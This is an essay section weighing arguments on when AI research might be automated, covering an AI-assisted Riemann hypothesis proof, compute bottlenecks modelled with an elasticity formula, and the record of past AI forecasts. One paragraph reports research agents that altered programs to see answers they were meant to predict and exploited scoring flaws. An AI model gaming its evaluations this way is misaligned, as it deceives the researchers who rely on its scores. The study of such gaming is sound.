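It is hard to test whether AI can have paradigm-changing ideas about AI, partly because, as the doctoral student said, people recognize such ideas only afterwards. Mathematics is a better place to test for such ideas, because its great open problems were famous long before language models existed, and experts had said in advance what kind of thinking a solution would require.

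In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. LEAP also asked its panelists about these problems, and some of those who doubted that AI would soon solve one wrote that it would need "deep conceptual breakthroughs", almost the same obstacle that the doctoral student named for AI research.

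The *Riemann hypothesis*, an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for how primes are distributed, was the most famous of the seven. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

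In September 2026, OpenAI solved a different Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the expected date for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Some forecasters rarely update their entries, so the date they really expected was probably a little earlier, but hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026.

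On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge credits both of them with the ideas. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced" its partner, and describes dozens of surprising contributions from Claude, including one about the structure of the argument that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

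This is very strong evidence against the claim that language models can't have deep ideas. The doctoral student was describing the models of 2025, perhaps correctly, but in mathematics that limit lasted at most about a year. The forecast from the 2023 survey was wrong by 24 years.

The proof also makes the models' tendency to connect ideas look less like a defect. Alpöge planned to combine two different ideas, and Tao had named a new connection as one of two ways the problem might be solved. If AI is unusually prone to connecting separate lines of work, and has been trained on far more of them than any person has read, it may find connections that people would miss. Many will be worthless, but mathematicians have a very good way of rejecting those.

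Doubters can still point out that Claude didn't choose the problem. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and a specialist chose the initial approach. So the proof is weak evidence about whether AI can find a question that nobody has thought to ask, or give up on a bad approach without a person's help. These gaps are real, but much narrower than the one the doctoral student described.

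### Where no proof checker can help

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that it was correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one set of checks, in which all 175,187 files passed and a second, independently written checker found no errors in anything the main theorems depend on. Mathematicians knew the proof was right well before they understood it. Rubinstein was also writing a guide to it for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

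A rival attempt shows the value of the checker most clearly. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Four days later, Williams reported that mathematicians were still working through it.

Some people expect AI's success in mathematics to carry over to AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws a similar lesson from AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Williams thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend very far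 beyond subjects like mathematics and coding.

The experiments by Si and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues partly support Yudkowsky and Patel. Training time and accuracy are easy to measure, and AI made real progress on both. But a good score is much weaker evidence than a proof, because a model can score well without solving the problem. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the program in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to redesign the test to prevent this. On a separate set of tasks, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents exploited flaws in the scoring. The rate fell from 55% to 32% as the agents improved, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

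Some decisions can't be scored. A company can measure whether a change makes training faster, but not whether it should have been working on something other than speed. It may find out years later, when a competitor does better with a different approach, but even then it won't know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. AI can't practice such decisions thousands of times and learn from the results, as it can with proofs.

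People have no proof checker for these decisions either. They learn from the same noisy experiments, and the experts in the 2025 study were poor at predicting which ideas would work. The lack of a checker makes AI research slow and uncertain for everyone, so it protects human researchers from automation only if they can learn more from weak evidence than AI can. The steady scores of the human ideas and the 2.1-minute training record suggest that the best human researchers still could in 2025.

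The doctoral student argued that current models couldn't produce paradigm-changing ideas, but told Field and colleagues that AI would probably find, within one or two years, significantly more efficient ways to do the main part of a language model's training. Because a computer can measure efficiency, this forecast fits the claim that choosing ideas is harder than testing them better than it fits a general doubt about AI's creativity.

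## Limits of computing power, data and experiment time

However good AI becomes at judging research ideas, someone still has to test them, which usually means training a model. Training takes chips, data and time, all of which are scarce. Researchers who cite these limits are making an unusually concrete argument about bottlenecks, because anyone with the right records could count the chips and the days.

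But human researchers face the same shortages. A company could automate all of its AI research and still make progress no faster than before if the machines had to wait for the same chips. A shortage of computing power is therefore a good reason to doubt that automation would greatly speed up progress, but a weaker reason to doubt that automation will come soon.

### How the limits would work

Suppose a company sets aside 10,000 chips for research, and a typical experiment needs 1,000 of them for ten days. The company can run ten experiments at once, or about 365 a year. If AI gives it a hundred times as many researchers, they may have a hundred times as many ideas, but the company can still run only about 365 experiments a year. The extra researchers help only if they choose better experiments, find ways to run them on fewer chips, or learn more from the results.

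More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to happen in sequence because each result determines what to try next. If each experiment takes ten days, a project that needs twelve in a row takes at least 120 days, no matter how fast the researchers think. The company could shorten each experiment by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point.

Researchers could run 365,000 experiments a year on the same chips if each were a thousandth of the size, but they might learn less from each one, because what works in a small model doesn't always work in a large one. For example, method A might have an error rate of 50% in a small model and method B 60%, while each tenfold increase in computing power cuts A's errors by 10% and B's by 15%. B would overtake A only after computing power had grown about 1,500-fold, so a company that compared them once,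 at a ten-thousandth of full scale, would choose the wrong method.

Researchers can guard against this by testing at several sizes and extending the trend. In the example, A's lead would shrink from 10 percentage points to 6 and then to about 3 as the tests grew, a strong hint that it may not last in larger models. Extending the trend doesn't help when a method has no effect in small models. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a researcher gave the possible example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

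One way data could run short is that developers may use up the good text for training. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that models might get past this fairly smoothly by training on data they generate themselves through trial and error, in simulations and in the real world. As with testing research ideas, this probably works best where a computer can check the results.

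Feedback from the real world may also be scarce. In their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarizes Arvind Narayanan's argument that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers have to try self-driving cars or travel-booking agents in real conditions so that the systems can learn from their failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. The argument is strong for products like these, but AI research happens mostly on computers, where the feedback comes from training runs. The argument therefore applies to research mainly when the aim is a system that has to work in the physical world, such as a robot.

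### Who named these limits

Limits on computing power came up in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, and limits on data in 5. The researchers don't break these counts down by employer, so it is unclear whether academics raised either limit more often than other participants. Only nine participants were academics, so at least two of the 11 who mentioned computing power were not academics. The one participant quoted on data was a scientist at a leading AI company, who saw no definite limit "other than maybe data".

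Not everyone who mentioned computing power doubted that AI research would soon be automated. Some thought limited computing power was an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

Three of the eight researchers Owen interviewed suggested that computing power could hold up automation even once AI was capable enough, because AI systems doing the research would need chips to run on. If they needed a lot, a company might prefer to use its chips for experiments and larger models. Unlike most versions of the argument, this one is about whether research would be automated, rather than how fast it would progress. However, a former company scientist told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. At anything close to that rate, companies would have a strong reason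 to provide the chips.

Owen's interviewees talked more about missing abilities than missing resources, naming reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over large amounts of material, deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on work such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or interpreting results. The four who discussed reliability pointed out that if people have to check everything an AI does, checking may take as much time as the AI saves.

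Two also worried that researchers who hadn't written the code themselves would understand their experiments less well. That is a real problem while people still interpret the results, but it would disappear if AI interpreted them too. Another two thought AI would struggle with work that researchers rarely write up, such as dealing with faults in large computer clusters. Models have little data on such work to learn from, though companies could train them on their own records.

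Only two of the eight were graduate students in university groups, so the study provides little evidence about academics in particular. One pessimist thought even a 20–50% productivity gain within five years would be extremely optimistic. That view now looks too pessimistic, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled by late 2026, mostly because of AI. However, METR measured a company's progress, not one person's productivity.

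The study that dealt most directly with computing power was based on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, not with academics. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson conducted the interviews in March 2024 for Forethought, a research organization. They asked the researchers to imagine that every employee of their company had been replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much thinking. Its supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have extra chips to run the copies.

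Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They gave these estimates of how much faster AI would progress:

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time it would take in the scenario | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
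| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

All of these are far smaller than 900, so the researchers clearly expected something other than thinking to limit the pace of research. They disagreed about how much better thinking could get out of the same chips. One expected that choosing smaller experiments would make experimental work ten times faster, while another expected a gain of only 5%. Some thought that avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question, would save a lot of computing power. Another thought that good researchers already choose their experiments about as well as anyone could, because the results are so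 noisy.

Leibowich and colleagues chose their interviewees through professional contacts and thought the group best represented researchers who expected fairly fast progress. The interviewees' agreement with skeptics that computing power is a bottleneck is more telling because they worked at the leading companies and had no obvious reason to play down automation. But the scenario they were given assumed that AI could already do all the research, so their answers are about how fast automated research would go and are not evidence that it is far away.

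### What the 2023 survey asked about research inputs

Grace and colleagues came close to asking about bottlenecks in their 2023 survey of AI authors. They asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on making training datasets larger and more available, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have had the largest effect, but that all five inputs played a substantial role.

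Unlike the survey's timing questions, this one was about what progress depends on. Respondents who believed that AI had advanced mainly because computing became cheaper had a reason to expect a slowdown if prices stopped falling. But the question covered only past progress, not whether a lack of computing power would delay the automation of AI research.

The wording also makes the ranking hard to interpret. For computing, "half" meant that costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale, a definition Grace and colleagues kept to match earlier surveys. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, or 58-fold over ten years. Half as far on a logarithmic scale is only 7.6-fold (the square root of 58). Respondents therefore had to imagine getting about an eighth as much computing for their money, but half as much effort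 from researchers. Computing may have ranked first partly because respondents had to imagine a larger cut to it.

Many respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues found far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. For researchers' effort, 0% means that half the effort would have produced just as much progress, and 100% means that it would have produced none, both of which are hard to believe. Some people may have read the question backwards and entered the share of progress that would have remained rather than the share lost. The result is decent evidence that AI researchers consider computing power important, but poor evidence that they consider it more important than anything else.

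### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

Whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula that assumes a *constant elasticity of substitution*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

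*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is the amount of effective research, *K* is the computing power available for it, and *L* is research labor, whether people or AI supply it. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a fixed supply of chips by adding more labor. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits research, however much labor the company adds.

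Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and σ is 0.5. Both exponents inside the brackets are then −1, and so is the one outside, which gives

*F* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

When *K* and *L* are both 1, *F* is also 1. If labor then grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, 0.5/*L* approaches 0 and *F* approaches 2. Unlimited labor with fixed computing power can therefore at most double the output, as in Amdahl's law when AI speeds up half of the work.

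The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity, as these results for equal weights and fixed computing power show:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the limit would be 512, so computing power would still leave room for an enormous speedup. A doubter therefore needs to show that the elasticity is well below 1.

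Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, computing power is probably a good substitute for labor. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that chips set no firm limit.

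Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips. As the best models get larger, an experiment at close to full size needs more computing power, so its price can rise even while computing gets cheaper. They found that this price had risen faster than wages, yet companies had not replaced experiments with people. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

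The two estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments predict large ones. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments are good enough, since cheaper computing then means more research, while the second is closer if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for experiments at, say, a thousandth of full size, but a fixed reduction in size doesn't change whether chips set a limit. To remove that limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

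The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the employee counts include people who did no research. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of that used for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs in the second version. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

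The assumed ratio may be wrong even for 2024, the year it came from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing that year on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, while the assumed ratio is one to three. The two figures may define research differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not change the estimated elasticity. But if the ratio is this uncertain for one year, there is little reason to trust that it stayed the same for ten years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the elasticity findings inconclusive.

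Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, but to describe how easily more work on some research tasks makes up for less work on others. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so this figure can't settle the question either. Tadepalli also objects to treating research labor as a single quantity, because that implies enough first-year students could replace one exceptional researcher. The same objection applies to *L* in the formula above. A million mediocre AI researchers and a few brilliant ones might count as the same amount of labor, but the brilliant ones would probably get much more out of each experiment.

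The Forethought interviews provide a rough check. With equal weights, 900 times as much labor would double output if the elasticity were 0.5 and raise it 20-fold if the elasticity were about 0.93. Nearly all the researchers' estimates fall in that range. Their intuitions therefore suggest that chips set a limit, but that limit could be anywhere from tight to very loose.

Anthropic's recent progress may soon provide a better test of how tightly computing power limits research. If the elasticity were 0.5, a company that had already doubled its pace through AI could speed up almost no further without more chips. METR's central estimate is that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. If that pace keeps rising much faster than the company's supply of chips, computing power limits research less tightly than an elasticity of 0.5 implies.

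### Automation without an explosion

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Many people still treat the automation of AI research and an intelligence explosion as one event, so doubts about the explosion can be mistaken for doubts about automation.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why automation might not lead to explosive progress. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. If AI's contribution to research grows more slowly than the difficulty of the remaining problems, progress will slow unless people keep adding chips or other resources. This could happen even if machines did all the research.

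They also used Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to estimate roughly how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without such additions. They calculated that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared. They think the gain has been rising, so it could cross the threshold soon, but they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

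Conversely, progress could accelerate before machines have taken over the whole job. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but progress can still keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and researchers. This requires AI both to take over the remaining tasks and to get more research out of each chip quickly enough. Progress accelerated this way in 49% of the simulations. The figure would presumably be lower if the model included the chips needed for experiments.

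In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already existed, and then described an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument "about even" odds (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

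The other answers were more cautious about the short run. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. These answers can't explain the late dates for automating the job of AI researcher, because they are about what would happen after machines had matched people at everything.

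Field and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 14 participants therefore doubted explosive growth without clearly dismissing self-improvement. At least seven of the 16 were not academics, though Field and colleagues report that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

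The definition of an intelligence explosion they gave participants was also demanding: exponential growth in AI's abilities that would eventually need no human involvement. Someone could reject that and still expect AI to do most AI research within a few years, or to double the pace of progress. One company scientist, for example, expected gradual change and objected to the idea that self-improvement doesn't happen until somebody one day gets it working.

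A small pilot study shows how much the two doubts can differ. Soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

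The experts gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The typical forecaster in both groups therefore thought the acceleration unlikely even with AI that capable. The exact figures are unreliable because so few people took part.

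The answers changed more when the condition was closer to full automation. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some of the superforecasters remained much more skeptical even then.

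## Caution drawn from failed predictions and academic culture

The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed named decades of unfulfilled promises as one source of the skepticism in universities. AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and have never delivered them on schedule, so perhaps nobody should take a company's promise of an automated researcher by 2028 at face value. A professor can doubt such a promise because of this record, without identifying an ability that AI lacks or expecting a shortage of chips.

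### The early promises

I. J. Good's early forecasts are the most relevant, because Good expected the first capable machine to start designing better ones. Muehlhauser (2016) traced these and many other predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful "artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 the guess was 1978, and in 1970 it was about 1994. Between 1959 and 1970, the expected date became about 15 years later.

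Other founders of the field were just as hopeful. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

Some of the best-known failed predictions are weaker evidence for caution than they seem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher interviewed for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but the same passage lists several kinds of work in which people would keep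 an economic advantage.

The optimism was also mostly limited to one period, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. One search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade, since much of the record consists of what a few founders said over about fifteen years.

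### How often the forecasts failed

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Fifteen of those dates (16%) had already passed without such a machine. Every forecast that had come due was wrong, though most of the other 80 had not yet come due.

Neither percentage is a usable failure rate. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast of an earlier date was wrong, however sensible it was. The failure rate for forecasts whose dates have passed will stay at 100% until someone builds human-level AI.

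More tellingly, Armstrong and Sotala found that over a third of the 95 forecasts predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The failed forecasts had followed a similar pattern. One explanation they discuss is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem important but falls too late to embarrass them during their career. Whatever the cause, forecasts that keep putting human-level AI about twenty years away are probably based more on habit than on knowledge.

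A survey from 1972 gives a fairer failure rate, because it also counts people who made no bold public claims. According to Muehlhauser, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. By 2022, no machine had reached that level, so nearly 60% had been too early. The survey is small, but it suggests that experts of the time were too optimistic more often than not, though far from always. A larger record may be hard to assemble, because forecasters often stated their long-range predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge them, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*.

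The next question is how large a discount such a record justifies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the promise = odds before × (chance of the promise if automation is near) / (chance of the promise if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that machines will take over AI research by 2030, and then hears a company promise it. If companies are equally likely to make that promise whether or not it is true, the chance stays at 10%. If they are twice as likely to make it when automation really is near, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%. A long record of empty promises can justify ignoring a new one, but a doubter needs some other argument to go below 10%.

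Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI, not that AI was far away. A later set of case studies, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), found that experts were generally overconfident and called for greater uncertainty in all types of predictions. This call also applies to a confident forecast that machines won't take over AI research before 2060.

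### When experts predicted too late

Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' forecasts from the 2016 survey with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, and to give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2026. AI did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. But the researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, which had not happened by the time of the article.

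In these examples, the researchers were too pessimistic about language and code and too optimistic about robots. AI research is mostly done with language and code, so slow progress in robotics may be the wrong reason to discount predictions that it will be automated. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1963 that people's predictions about technology are usually far too conservative because they tend to extend past progress in a straight line, while technology often grows exponentially.

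Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress that needs only work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind and very bad at predicting insight. In these terms, most company scientists in the interviews expected automation to come from grind, while several academics thought it would need an insight.

Even if the academics are right, the insight may not come late. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude found one in November 2026, years before most forecasters expected it.

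### Forecasts of things that people can measure

Armstrong and Sotala also drew on psychological research showing that experts' judgment is most reliable when they make similar judgments repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast next year's score on an AI benchmark get that feedback, but Good, Simon and Minsky had none about human-level AI.

Forecasts of this second kind have a much better record. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, made technical predictions in 2021 that even the prominent skeptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call "eerily accurate" in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They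 add that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

One company scientist gave Field and colleagues a forecast that can be checked against measurements within two years. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. The scientist thought this length had been doubling about every four months since 2024 and that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. At that rate, AI would reach 40-hour tasks about 20 months after the interviews, in the spring of 2027.

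Forecasters can predict a measurement correctly but misinterpret it. Many early AI scientists believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Machines eventually mastered chess with very little of what people need for other kinds of thinking. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy," in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they are already on the way to a truly intelligent one.

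The failure rate of past AI predictions is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI will complete 40-hour tasks by 2027, but a much stronger reason to doubt that an AI that can complete them could replace a researcher.

### What academics said about their surroundings

One professor told Field and colleagues that skepticism is "a cultural thing in academia", where people take a lack of criticism as a sign that someone doesn't know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. The AI scientist Drew McDermott voiced the same fear in 1976, when he wrote that AI as a whole had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore "on the border of crackpottery".

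Not every academic in this skeptical culture is a skeptic. The professor who described the culture saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Another doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. That fits the 2023 survey, in which only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about the timing of high-level machine intelligence. In a University College London survey, described in an article published by Responsible AI UK, only 2% of researchers named superintelligent or sentient systems as their greatest worry about AI, and about 3% named a threat to human existence. This evidence is less direct, since people may often think about something that isn't their greatest worry.

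The share who named a threat to human existence was about the same in universities and industry. The cultural divide may therefore separate a handful of AI companies from everyone else, rather than companies from universities. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo also doubted an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese AI companies cared mainly about applications that make money. At the leading Western companies, every participant reported regular conversations about AI improving itself, and some said management encouraged these conversations.

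The harshest claim about universities came from a scientist at a leading company, who said academics couldn't talk about these scenarios for fear of losing funding. None of the academics whom Field and colleagues quote says this, so the claim is weak evidence about how grants work, though it may be better evidence of what company researchers think of academics.

### Reasons and causes

A *reason* for a belief bears on whether it is true, while a *social cause* is something in a person's surroundings that led them to hold it. For example, "AI agents can't determine when to abandon a failing experiment" is a reason to doubt that they will soon replace researchers, but "my colleagues would laugh at me if I said otherwise" is only a social cause of that doubt.

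Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. Many people believe that smoking is dangerous only because their parents told them so, and they are right. Philosophers use the term *genetic fallacy* for rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

The cause of an opinion still affects how much weight it deserves. If academics would doubt automation whether or not it was close, their doubt is no evidence that it is far away. This is a serious problem for surveys that collect dates without reasons, because readers can only count how many people gave each answer, and researchers who absorbed their doubts from the same departments did not form them independently. It is hardly a problem for an argument whose steps the reader can check.

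Younger researchers can also absorb a well-founded caution from academic culture without learning the reasons for it. AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" for a collapse of funding and interest. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, McDermott and other senior scientists reminded their colleagues of earlier failed predictions and urged them not to overpromise again. A doctoral student who learned this caution secondhand may be wise to keep it, but may not know what evidence should make them drop it.

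Wrongly predicting automated research also seems to be riskier for an academic's reputation than wrongly dismissing it. It may make them look like a crackpot for years, whereas many of their colleagues will have wrongly dismissed it too. If this is right, academics probably express more doubt in public than they feel.

### The same test for company researchers

Social pressures shape what researchers at AI companies believe too. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that doing so depends on managing investors' expectations. More skeptical participants argued that this rewards companies for exaggerating, because they answer to investors rather than peer reviewers.

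Money may explain what executives say in public better than what their scientists believe. Even though Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous, most of the company scientists saw a clear path to automated research. Self-selection is a more likely explanation for their answers, since company participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the leading companies.

A correction to Armstrong and Sotala's study provides some evidence of this effect. They had reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, but as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Both of them accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecasters'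 backgrounds:

| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who had chosen to work on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though the data are sparse. Working on the problem may have informed their forecasts, but people who think general AI is close also have more reason to work on it.

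Unlike the other causes, company researchers' closeness to the technology can improve their judgment. Someone who uses an unreleased model every day knows things about it that a professor doesn't. That knowledge is more useful for judging what AI can do now than for predicting which obstacles will appear later.

A former company scientist said that people inside the companies remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and the objections critics raised at the time, which "just turned out to be false". This reply to the academics is also based on past failures, but it supports the opposite conclusion, that the new objections will probably fail because earlier ones did.

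It therefore has the same weaknesses. People remember the objections that failed more easily than those that held up. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the AI methods of the day, but AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented it. Muehlhauser read the original and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Success stories can mislead in a similar way. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits to having thought that several acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI, but they turned out to be enormously successful. Their success is a fair reason to take such people more seriously, but a list of successes leaves out everyone who committed just as heavily to an earlier wave of AI and failed.

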